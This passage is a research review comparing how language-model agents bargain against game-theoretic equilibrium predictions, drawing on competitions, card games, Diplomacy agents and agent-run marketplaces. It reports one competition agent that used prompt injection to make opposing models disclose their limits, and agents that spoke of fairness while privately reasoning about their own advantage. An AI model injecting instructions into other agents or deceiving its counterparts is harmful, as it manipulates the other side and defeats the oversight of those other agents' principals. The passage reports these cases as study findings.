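Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, surveyed fifteen studies and concluded that language models are consistently "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging" than people. Only the last of these descriptions means that models come closer to equilibrium than people do. A fairer offer in an ultimatum game is further from the subgame-perfect prediction, and cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma departs from the only equilibrium.

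The survey's table is also less uniform than its summary. It lists no human participants for two of the fifteen studies. A third measured how people change their play when they think they are facing a language model. In several entries on ultimatum games, models roughly matched people. Teo took some entries from abstracts or search excerpts and could rarely find the size of a difference. One of the few figures is for GPT-3.5, which cooperated in 65 percent of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37 percent for people.

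The entry most relevant to bargaining runs against the general conclusion. It reports that GPT-4 and other models played worse than people in Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. A and B have much the same problem in the 40/60 game.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports a much larger set of tests, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 well-known games in 51,906 trials. In competitive games, the models came close to what theory predicts. For example, they chose each side about equally often in matching pennies. But their cooperation rates in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

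Affonso also included versions of the demand game, which is like the 40/60 game but lets each side ask for any share. Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 percent on average. Two agents making such demands would rarely fail to agree, but they would leave at least 18 percent of the money unclaimed, and either could gain by asking for more. This is the same mistake as both asking for 40 in the 40/60 game. Affonso ran only one trial per condition for the newest models, so the figures for any single model are rough.

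Vickrey auctions are a useful comparison because a bidder doesn't need to predict what others will do. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder can do no better than bid what the item is worth to it. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two models in 30 auctions each. One bid its exact value every time. The other did so in only 3.3 percent of trials, though its bids were usually close. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most in every auction, so the difference between the models would not have been visible from the outcomes alone.

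### Have the models memorized the answers?

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that classic games probably appear in models' training data, which may influence their behavior in ways that don't generalize. A model trained on a textbook about the ultimatum game may reproduce the solution without being able to work out the solution to a new game. Its training data probably also includes reports of experiments with people, so it could reproduce either a tiny offer or an even split.

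Teo attributes how models play mainly to memory. If models recall the textbook solution to a famous game, they should play close to theory there and depart from it in unfamiliar games. The ultimatum results are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the ultimatum game is one of the most famous and only one of Araujo and Uhlig's six models came close to the textbook answer.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models are not playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from memory, because their styles differ greatly even though they were presumably all trained on the same literature. This is some evidence against memorization, but the models could also be drawing on different parts of that literature. A better test is to give them games that nobody has written about.

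In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that could solve famous games by name. They gave it unnamed tables of random payoffs in which one player's gain was the other's loss, and asked for an equilibrium. They counted a table as solved if the best of four attempts came close to an equilibrium. The model solved 34 percent of tables with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five. Giving every action the same probability would have solved 18, 4 and 4 percent. The model did worse when shown three solved examples. Knowing famous games gave this model little ability to solve new ones.

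Stronger models do much better on new games. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, used a program to generate 50 card games with betting, each with its own rules, and had twelve models play them. Because the games were new, the models could not have relied on memory of published solutions. The researchers could solve 27 of the games exactly. In those, ten of the models played a total of 1,080 deals against an equilibrium strategy. The five strongest models broke even, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. In 99.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's decisions, no other move would have done better against the equilibrium player.

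But a player can break even against an equilibrium opponent without playing the equilibrium. In matching pennies, someone who always chooses heads breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every time to one who notices the pattern. Shadarevian and colleagues found that models typically didn't randomize as the equilibrium requires, and the strongest nearly always gave the same answer in the same situation. The researchers estimate that an opponent who exploited this habit in these games would gain only about 0.06 chips per deal against the best models.

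The card games also differed from bargains in that one side's gain was the other's loss, so a player who followed an equilibrium strategy would average at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent did. In a bargain, two players who each follow an equilibrium strategy can still end up with nothing if their strategies belong to different equilibria.

Another of their experiments measured how much it helps to know the opponent's strategy. Three models wrote complete strategies for 20 of the card games, and other models played against those strategies, sometimes with the opponent's strategy printed in the rules. On five games that the researchers could solve, they scored each player from 0 (the worst possible reply to the opponent's strategy) to 1 (the best).

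| Player | Strategy shown | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are due to luck in the deals. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came very close to a best reply when they knew the strategy they were replying to, and did noticeably worse when they had to guess it. Their ability was the same in both cases, so they fell short mostly because they lacked the knowledge of the other side that equilibrium assumes players have. The weaker Llama 3.3 70B did no better with the information than without it.

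### Fairness, error and instructions

The Cooperative AI Foundation also objects that if agents are not competent at pursuing goals, their cooperation may not reflect any strategic intention. The same could be said of their failures to play an equilibrium. How much this matters depends on why an agent departed from the prediction.

Some departures from the equilibrium are plainly errors. Liang and Xu told both sides to refuse any contract that would lose them money, but 36 percent of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's ended in a contract that would lose one side money. In most of these cases the buyer had overestimated its revenue. Such mistakes are a poor guide to how a more capable agent would bargain. The three best models made none when they bargained with copies of themselves, and only three in their 1,440 negotiations with one another, all with Qwen3-Max as the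 seller. With copies of themselves, though, those models took an average of 3.25 rounds to agree, and they too produced less extreme divisions than the equilibrium. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain these results, but the models may have failed at the harder task of working out what each offer would reveal.

Generosity can also come from a mistaken belief about what the other side will accept. In Araujo and Uhlig's study, many of the models that made large offers explained that they were trying to avoid a refusal. Mistral 7B, for instance, advised a person to keep $1 of $10 and give an AI the other $9. Its stated reason was to make sure of a deal, though Mistral itself would usually have settled for about half. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations may not reveal how a model reached its answer.

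An agent's talk of fairness is weak evidence that it intends to be fair. Liang and Xu used a language model to compare their agents' messages to each other with the agents' private reasoning. It found cases in which an agent appealed to fairness while reasoning privately about its own advantage.

The best evidence that some models' choices depend on something besides their own payoff comes from the last round of a repeated game. If two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the tenth round. Both should then defect in the ninth, since nothing they do there will affect what happens next, and so on back to the start. In Affonso's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round 57 percent of the time, compared with the 10 to 20 percent typical of people. It cooperated selectively, 93 percent of the time after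 the other player had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after a defection.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games through round nine and never in round ten, so it clearly took the last round into account. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but can't rule out that Claude doesn't reason backward from the last round in these games. Gemini's behavior may be consistent with equilibrium, because cooperation until near the end can be an equilibrium if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other will always return cooperation.

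Other departures depend on how the model interprets its task. Llama 3.3 70B gave away most of the money when playing for itself but kept most of it for a person it was advising. This pattern fits training to help users better than it fits a fixed preference for fairness. The model may therefore be acting on different payoffs from those the researcher wrote down, in which case the calculated equilibrium solves a different game from the one the model is playing.

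The incompetence objection is strongest when the forecast is about future agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that developers currently shape models' motives mainly by training them to be helpful and harmless, so today's models are probably a poor guide to agents trained for other purposes. But a forecast about today's agents has to include their errors and habits, whatever the cause. For example, GPT-4o-mini sometimes agrees to lose money when it negotiates as a buyer.

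## Does equilibrium play pay against the AI agents now in use?

Most language-model agents don't play their part of an equilibrium, so a bargainer who meets them may earn more by studying what they accept than by playing an equilibrium strategy. In August 2026, a public contest gave the builders of several hundred AI agents a reason to test this.

### The GLEE Competition

The GLEE Competition (2026) offered $6,000 in prizes and used the three games from Shapira and colleagues' benchmark. The first is a bargaining game that follows Rubinstein's model of alternating offers. Each player has a discount factor of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1, and the players only sometimes know which round is the last. In the second game, a seller and a buyer haggle over the price of a product, and delay doesn't reduce their payoffs. In the third, a seller who knows whether a product is good tries to persuade a buyer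 to buy it, 20 times in a row.

Each entrant's agent played against a shared pool of other entrants' agents, people, and programs run by the organizers. The rules allowed hand-written programs as well as language models, so the results don't measure performance against language models alone.

The organizers scored each game by comparing the player's payoff with those that others had earned in the same role and under the same settings. They adjusted the resulting percentile for the strength of the opponent. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, give the formula that turns it into a rating, where p is the percentile written as a fraction:

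rating = 2000 + 8000 × (p − 0.5).

A median payoff earns an agent a rating of 2,000 for that game, and each percentile point is worth 80 rating points. After each game, the agent's overall rating moves a little toward its rating for that game. An agent does well by getting more than other players got in the same position, even if its opponent gets more than it does.

### Equilibrium shares with limits

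One entrant used no language model at all. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, describe a program that first calculates the share it would get in subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the last round is known, it reasons backward from there. Otherwise it uses Rubinstein's formula, after multiplying both discount factors by 0.97 to allow for the chance that the game will stop. It then adjusts the result. For a pot of 100, the most it will demand is

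min(max(min(equilibrium share, 70), pool target, 52), 80).

The program starts with the equilibrium share, capped at 70. If the pool target is higher, the program raises the demand to that target. The target is the 90th percentile of what past players earned in the same position early in a game, and later falls toward the 25th. The program then limits the demand to between 52 and 80.

Suppose the program has a discount factor of 1, its opponent has 0.8, and the number of rounds is hidden. The program's equilibrium share is 91%, but it lowers this to 70% unless the pool target is higher. If both discount factors are 0.9 and the game has twelve rounds, the first proposer's equilibrium share is only 38%, because the opponent will make the last offer, but the program asks for at least 52%. An early version followed the equilibrium here and opened by asking for less than half. After studying 77,467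 games in the benchmark's public data, Srivastava and Aqlan called that their largest design error.

### Replaying the games without the limits

To find out how much these adjustments were worth, Srivastava and Aqlan replayed 4,000 of the program's bargaining games from each of three periods with several versions of the program. In a replay, the opponent repeats its offers from the real game and accepts offers according to a fixed threshold consistent with what it accepted and refused in that game. When the logs don't determine how it would have answered an offer, a statistical model predicts its answer.

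The equilibrium-only version left out the limits, pool targets and other rules the designers had added from experience. Another version proposed only even splits and normally refused anything less than half. The table shows how far each version fell below the full program.

| Version | Replays counted | Aug 22–24 | Aug 25–27 | Aug 28–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium only | All | −2,007 | −1,994 | −2,006 |
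| Equilibrium only | Logs fix every opponent move | −418 | −619 | −678 |
| Even splits only | All | −1,136 | −1,114 | −1,074 |
| Even splits only | Logs fix every opponent move | −443 | −597 | −603 |

Losing 2,000 points means falling from about the 57th percentile to the 32nd. Most of that loss, however, depends on how the replays modeled opponents. The equilibrium-only version failed to reach a deal in about a third of its replays, while the full program almost always reached one. But once a replayed opponent ran out of logged offers, it conceded at most another 1.7 percent of the pot, and a real opponent might have conceded more.

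Srivastava and Aqlan could check the replays against live results for one change. A version that always opened with an even split and accepted low offers early lost 188 points in the real competition and 356 to 379 points in the replays. The replays correctly showed a loss but roughly doubled its size.

The smaller losses, of 418 to 678 points, are therefore the more reliable evidence against equilibrium play, and they still amount to 5 to 8 percentile points. By this measure, an agent that worked out the equilibrium did about as badly as one that always insisted on half.

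The ratings show that equilibrium play ranked low, but not how much money it lost. The replays compared payoffs with those of the 13 older language models in the benchmark, which often split the pot evenly. When many payoffs are bunched at 50, an agent that gets 51 instead of 49 can rank above many of the others by gaining just 2 percent of the pot.

The full program wasn't outstanding either, as its designers' account finished 26th of 71. Four agents that ended the contest running the same policy had final bargaining ratings between 1,987 and 2,231, so a 200-point difference between two entrants may mean little. The replays show that knowledge of the pool improved this equilibrium-based program, but not that adding limits to an equilibrium is the best way to build a bargainer.

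### What the opponents would accept

The same logs show where the equilibrium went wrong. Srivastava and Aqlan looked at 19,454 opponents that had both accepted and refused offers from the researchers' agents. About 93 percent of these opponents behaved as if they had a single threshold for the whole game, refusing every offer at or below it and accepting every offer above it. The researchers then estimated how that threshold varied with the settings.

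In games where both sides knew which round was last and could send messages, AI opponents faced a player with a discount factor of 0.95. When that player would make the last offer, the opponents' median threshold was 0.28 of the pot if their own discount factor was 0.8, and about 0.52 if it was 1. Rubinstein's formula gives 0.17 and 1, respectively.

That comparison is only approximate because the formula assumes that the game has no last round. If the game ends after twelve rounds, as it does in the benchmark when players know the end point, we can calculate the threshold by reasoning backward from the last round. The table gives the equilibrium threshold for the opponent's first chance to accept an offer.

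| Opponent's discount factor | Who would make the last offer | Estimated threshold | Equilibrium, twelve rounds | Equilibrium, no last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | The other player | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 1 | The other player | 0.51–0.52 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 0.8 | The opponent | 0.31–0.32 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1 | The opponent | 0.55–0.56 | 1 | 1 |

More patient opponents held out for more, as the theory predicts. But the right to make the last offer raised opponents' thresholds by only about 0.04, while in equilibrium it should have raised them by 0.20 for impatient opponents and 0.77 for patient ones.

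An equilibrium player therefore offers these opponents too little in some cases and too much in others. When it has the last offer, it will offer a patient opponent 23 out of 100, which most will refuse. When a patient opponent has the last offer, the equilibrium player will give up the entire pot, although the opponent would probably have settled for 56. The prediction is accurate in one of the four cases, where an impatient opponent has the last offer, but a player without the data could not have known which case that was.

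These thresholds are estimates, and Srivastava and Aqlan say their model is least reliable just below an even split. Many opponents accept exactly half but refuse slightly less, and the model's smooth curve can't capture that jump.

### How other entrants fared

The agent in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) also started from Rubinstein's formula, and Arnold also had to limit how closely the agent followed it. When an opponent's discount factor was hidden, the agent estimated it by finding the factor that would make the opponent's demand an equilibrium demand. This works only if the opponent is playing the equilibrium. In one case, a single demand from an erratic opponent raised the estimate from 0.82 to 0.92, and the agent made a large concession when it would otherwise have opened with a fair offer. Arnold made the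 estimate change more slowly and limited the agent's shares to between 30 and 70 percent. The agent finished 55th of 198 teams. In simulations, it did best against opponents that responded rationally to what they knew, and it did worse the less rationally they responded.

Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks*, produced the winning entry without starting from an equilibrium. They had GPT-5.5 write a program, study the records of its games and revise it through 725 versions. The final version asked for 55 percent in all 63 situations where its opening rule applied, and it was quick to refuse low offers. During development, GPT-5.5 twice switched on, then switched off, a rule based on Rubinstein's model for answering offers, all within eight versions. GPT-5.5 didn't keep the rule, but the records don't show that it was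 losing points.

A program fitted to a pool of opponents can do worse when the pool changes, a weakness that equilibrium calculations don't have. Galat and Rizoiu found that a set of named opponents went from accepting 45 percent of near-even offers to accepting 33 percent over 18 hours. Later, the rating of Galat and Rizoiu's own agent in the bargaining game climbed to 2,431 and then fell by nearly 400 within a day, although the agent was playing as before. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a more drastic failure, in which an agent that had learned to negotiate in isolated pairs made far fewer deals once rival agents were competing with it for scarce demand.

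A strategy that works against the whole pool may also be wrong for a particular opponent. In Shapira and colleagues' games, Mistral Large ranked 11th of 13 models when it made the first offer. But against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it earned more in that role than any other model.

### Does equilibrium protect against exploitation?

An agent that has adapted to its usual opponents can be exploited by one that learns how it plays. Srivastava and Aqlan's program, for example, accepts less as a long game goes on, eventually as little as 15 percent of the pot. Its code is now public, so a patient opponent could read it, refuse every deal until the program will accept that little, and take most of the money.

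The usual measure of this risk is exploitability, how much an opponent could gain by playing the best reply to an agent's strategy. Equilibrium strategies limit it by definition, because if A plays its part of an equilibrium, B's part is already a best reply. B therefore can't get more than its equilibrium payoff, however carefully it studies A.

This limit on B's payoff doesn't guarantee A anything in a bargain, as it would in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. If A always asks for 60 in the 40/60 game, B can't get more than 40, but A gets nothing whenever B also asks for 60. If A always asks for 40, it is sure to get 40, but B can get 60. A therefore can't both hold B to 40 and be sure of a deal.

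Language models do appear to need some protection. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 ICLR workshop study, tested them in auctions, markets and public goods games, where players decide how much to pay toward something they all share. The researchers chose games with calculable equilibria and included opponents that tried to exploit the models. The models conceded too much, were swayed by the first figure mentioned and gave in to pressure. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) had already found that an agent could earn considerably more from the models of the time by pretending to be desperate or by insulting them.

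Pleas and insults don't work on an equilibrium player because they don't change its calculation, but they don't work on any other program that ignores them either. Fu and colleagues' program at first accepted certain offers when the opponent's message called them final. GPT-5.5 removed that rule, which made the program harder to manipulate but no closer to an equilibrium.

Firm bargaining can also lose deals. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against a seller that begged for a better price. GPT-5.4 reached a deal 89 percent of the time and scored 0.42 on a measure of how good a bargain the buyer gets. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained to negotiate scored 0.70 but reached a deal only 77 percent of the time.

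An agent that aims for an equilibrium may also miss it by enough to lose the protection it offers. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA to play a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy. In this version one side's gain is the other's loss, so a true equilibrium strategy would have been safe. DORA learned by playing against itself and computing an approximate equilibrium on every turn. It beat top human players with an average score of 87 percent over 26 games. The researchers then trained a second program solely to beat DORA, and it won about 90 percent of the time.

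### Self-play and human conventions in Diplomacy

The full game of Diplomacy has seven players, who compete for territory on a map of Europe. Only one player can win outright, but hardly anyone gets far without cooperating. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. An attack often succeeds only if another player orders a unit to support it, and the support must match the attack exactly. Bakhtin and colleagues used the version without messages, in which players can show what they intend only through their moves. Players therefore have to coordinate on who helps whom without discussing it, which is a problem of equilibrium selection.

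The researchers trained a seven-player DORA in the same way, without human games. An agent as good as its rivals would score about 14 percent. One DORA scored 11 percent against six copies of an agent trained on human games, while one copy of that agent scored only 1 percent against six DORAs. Two versions of DORA that differed only in their random starting points also did badly when each played among copies of the other, scoring 3 and 7.5 percent. Each version had apparently developed its own conventions.

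A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, presented an agent called Diplodocus that stayed closer to human play. They first trained a model to imitate people. Diplodocus then also learned by playing against itself, but with a changed payoff:

expected score − λ × distance from the imitated human play.

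With a large λ, an agent plays much as people do, and with a small λ it mostly pursues its score. When Diplodocus planned a move, it treated every player's λ as uncertain, so it expected a mixture of the two. It chose its own move using a small λ. It was still computing an equilibrium, but of a game that penalizes players for departing from human play.

The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament with 62 people, along with DORA and an agent that had learned the best reply to the imitation model. Each agent played 50 games against six people, with no other AI in the game. The ranks are among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

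| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger pull toward human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| Best reply to the imitation model | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The margins of error are 3 or 4 percentage points, so luck could partly explain the order of the top three agents, but it probably doesn't explain DORA's low score. The best-reply agent was trained to take account of human habits, yet it scored slightly lower than Diplodocus in this tournament. It fell further behind in a separate test among AI agents, scoring 18 percent against 28 and 29 percent for the two versions of Diplodocus. Bakhtin and colleagues think it had adapted too closely to the imitation model, which makes bad mistakes more often than people do.

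## What else decides the deals that AI agents strike?

DORA did badly against people in Diplomacy because it didn't share their conventions, which aren't in the game's rules. Agents that haggle over prices have habits of their own. An equilibrium forecast uses only the rules, the payoffs and what each side knows, so it doesn't change unless one of those does. But when researchers changed the model or its instructions and kept all three fixed, or nearly so, the deals changed.

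A theorist can often explain such a finding by adding detail to the model of the game. If polite agents get better deals, perhaps the model should treat how far an agent will concede as private information, which politeness reveals. If agents settle on round numbers, those numbers may be focal points. These explanations may be correct, but they only help a forecaster who can learn the missing detail before the talks begin.

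### The model doing the bargaining

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Each employee got $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they would buy or sell and at what prices. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees handed over the actual goods.

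Anthropic ran three more versions of the market at the same time, with the same people and belongings. In the real market and one of the others, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences were large relative to the median price of $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

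Anthropic warns that these figures cover only completed deals, so Opus may have gained partly by finding better opportunities as well as by haggling better. Either way, the owners' limits were the same in all four markets. Bargaining skill also differs from patience, which some models treat as a private characteristic. A patient player in Rubinstein's game gets more because it loses less by waiting, and Opus had no such advantage over Haiku. If one strategy earns more than another from the same goods and the same trading partners, the lower-earning strategy wasn't a best reply. At least some of the Haiku agents were therefore not playing an equilibrium.

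The agents' owners didn't seem to notice the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Customers who can't tell the difference won't abandon agents that bargain badly, which might otherwise have left a population closer to equilibrium.

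The deal also depends on which models are bargaining. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six models haggle over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. Each model played 120 games as seller and 120 as buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to outperform its opponents in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a weak buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles, although it scored close to GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks. A forecaster therefore can't rank bargainers by general ability alone, or by how well they sell.

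Ríos and colleagues write that the models reached "distinct, model-specific strategic equilibria". They did not test whether any model's strategy was a best reply to the others, so a safer description is that each model had its own way of bargaining.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees at six offices each gave away a book. Each employee's agent chatted with them for five minutes about what they liked to read, then tried to trade for a book they would enjoy. The researchers reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

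Project Swap also tested how well the agents knew their owners' tastes. Each owner ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the owner's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their owners, not because they traded badly. Equilibrium theory can accommodate this, since a player who is unsure of its payoff can maximize its expected payoff. But a forecaster who calculated an equilibrium from the owners' real tastes would still predict the wrong trades.

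### Opening offers

In Rubinstein's equilibrium, the responder accepts the first offer, so the opening price is always the final price. A close link between the two is therefore consistent with equilibrium. An opening price that doesn't reflect the payoffs would be evidence against it.

Ríos and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play 100 games against a copy of itself, with the seller's cost drawn at random from 20 to 40 and the buyer's limit from 60 to 80. The sellers mostly opened at 50 or another multiple of five, whatever their costs. Opening and final prices had a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, where 1 would mean the two always rose and fell together. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned.

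Those correlations probably exaggerate the influence of the opening offer. The study measured each price by its position between the two sides' limits. A price of 50 is three quarters of the way from 20 to 60, but only a quarter of the way from 40 to 80. If every game opened at 50 and ended near 50, their measured positions would rise and fall together as the limits changed, even if the opening offer had no effect on the final price.

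The price of 50 could be a focal point. It is halfway between the average seller's cost and the average buyer's limit, and it left both sides better off in every game. It is harder to explain as a signal of private information, because buyers can learn little about sellers' costs from a price that sellers ask regardless of those costs. Using the focal point in a forecast would require knowing beforehand that these models tend to choose multiples of five.

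*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a house-sale game in which the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People who played this game typically settled at $230,000. When two older, smaller models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, bargained with copies of themselves, the median price was $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus. The buyers' offers centered on that figure, and GPT-4.1-mini's sellers often revealed their lowest price early, against instructions.

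The researchers then changed each side's bargaining power. A strong seller had a good alternative to the deal and little time pressure, while a weak seller had a poor alternative and a lot of time pressure. Almost any theory of bargaining predicts a higher price for the strong seller. The table shows median prices when the prompts also described the house and its neighborhood.

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller |
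|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 |

Three of the models settled at the same price in both cases, and o4-mini's weak sellers did better than its strong ones. Describing the house and nearby sales had a large effect, even though it didn't change either side's limits. Without the description, GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios Shah and colleagues tried, compared with a median between $230,000 and $233,800 when it was included. A richer game might explain that shift, since prices of nearby houses could serve as focal points, but it couldn't explain why bargaining power made no difference to the price.

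### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent may not benefit from knowing what its counterpart wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, color and warranty. Each agent had a private formula for valuing each term. In some negotiations, the researchers gave the buyer, the seller or both a ranked summary of what the other side cared about. They ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement, using the model Qwen3-235B.

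Informing only the seller helped the buyer. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal contract, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The seller's drop could be due to chance. But an informed seller should be able to gain by giving up terms that matter more to the buyer than to itself and asking for a higher price in return, and there is no sign of such a gain. The share of talks that failed also rose, from 13 to 22 percent.

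Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning, and found that informed agents usually identified the other side's main priorities correctly. But sellers tended to give the buyer what it wanted without getting anything in return. When the two sides wanted a different car model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice 63 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as those who didn't.

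The final price was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price, and much more closely related to the first price proposed. This correlation doesn't show that the first price caused the final one, since an agent that opens high may also concede slowly. But it fits the other evidence that these agents adjusted from a starting number instead of working out what each concession was worth.

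The researchers tried to fix the problem by making agents state, before every offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. When both sides were informed, this raised the failure rate from 13 to 20 percent and did not make the deals more efficient.

In the card games that Shadarevian and colleagues generated, strong models came very close to a best reply once they could see the opponent's strategy. The car sellers knew only the buyer's preferences, so they still had to work out how the buyer would respond to each proposal over several turns. They also ran on a different, older model. Their failure still counts against the equilibrium forecast, because adding private information to the game can't explain why an agent gives up terms it could have traded for something in return.

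### Manner and instructions

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to be friendly, and others told them to bargain hard. Sellers whose agents were told to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. After adjusting for asking price, Anthropic found that the instruction had no statistically significant effect on sale prices. Buyers who gave the same instruction paid an estimated 56 cents more, also well within the range of chance. With only 69 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

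A far larger experiment did find that an agent's manner mattered. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition at MIT in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents held 180,098 negotiations, some over only the price of a table or chair and others over the many terms of a job or rental contract. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs) and separately on dominance (firmness and advocacy for one's own needs), so an agent could score high on both.

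Warm agents earned more than cold ones in both kinds of negotiation because they reached more deals. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. Among contract negotiations that ended in agreement, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents got more out of the deals they made, and in the price negotiations they also earned more overall, despite a greater risk of deadlock.

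The 40/60 game involves a similar choice. An agent that asks for 40 always gets a deal, while one that asks for 60 gets nothing if its opponent also asks for 60. If opponents ask for 60 more than a third of the time, asking for 40 earns more on average. Warm agents may have done well in the contract negotiations because so many of their opponents were stubborn, and warmth would then help less if fewer were.

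A theorist could therefore explain part of the result by treating warmth as a sign of willingness to concede, provided opponents read the sign correctly. It is still unclear whether the warm tone itself had any effect, because the entrants chose their own instructions, and someone who writes a warm prompt may also write a more flexible one. Warm agents asked more questions and thanked their opponents more, but nobody varied the tone while holding the offers fixed.

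One successful agent used prompt injection, a tactic that is hard to fit into any standard game. Its messages included text written to make another language model treat it as an instruction, which got opponents to reveal what they were prepared to offer. When they then proposed something worse, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" It was among the best in the competition at claiming value, but in the bottom 12 percent for how satisfied its opponents were afterward. A player in equilibrium reveals its limit only if doing so is in its interest. A game could include a move that forces the other side to do so, but a forecaster would need to know which models the move works on.

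The agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations was told to analyze both sides' priorities at length before negotiating and to keep the analysis hidden. Only one other agent left its opponents more satisfied. So detailed instructions can change results a lot, even if telling an agent to be tough makes little difference.

### What the agents are told about each other

Unlike an agent's tone, what each side knows is part of the game, so equilibrium predictions change with it. A person deciding alone can't lose by learning more, because they can ignore what they learn. But in a game, the other players may also act differently once they have the information, and the predicted outcome can be worse for everyone. A bad result from disclosure therefore doesn't by itself show that the theory failed.

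*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, varying only what the agents knew. In its bargaining game, a buyer and a seller took turns proposing a price, and each knew its own limit. In one version they also learned that a mutually beneficial price existed, and in another they learned each other's exact limits. The talks lasted two, four or six messages, and the agent sending the last one could only accept or refuse.

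When both sides know the limits and delay carries no penalty, the side that starts gets the whole surplus in the subgame-perfect equilibrium at all three lengths, because it also makes the last offer. With two messages, GPT-5.1 came close to this. Its sellers got 97.3 percent of the surplus when they started and 0.4 percent when the buyer did. When the agents knew only that a deal was possible, the model was much further from equilibrium, with shares of 68.8 and 27.4 percent.

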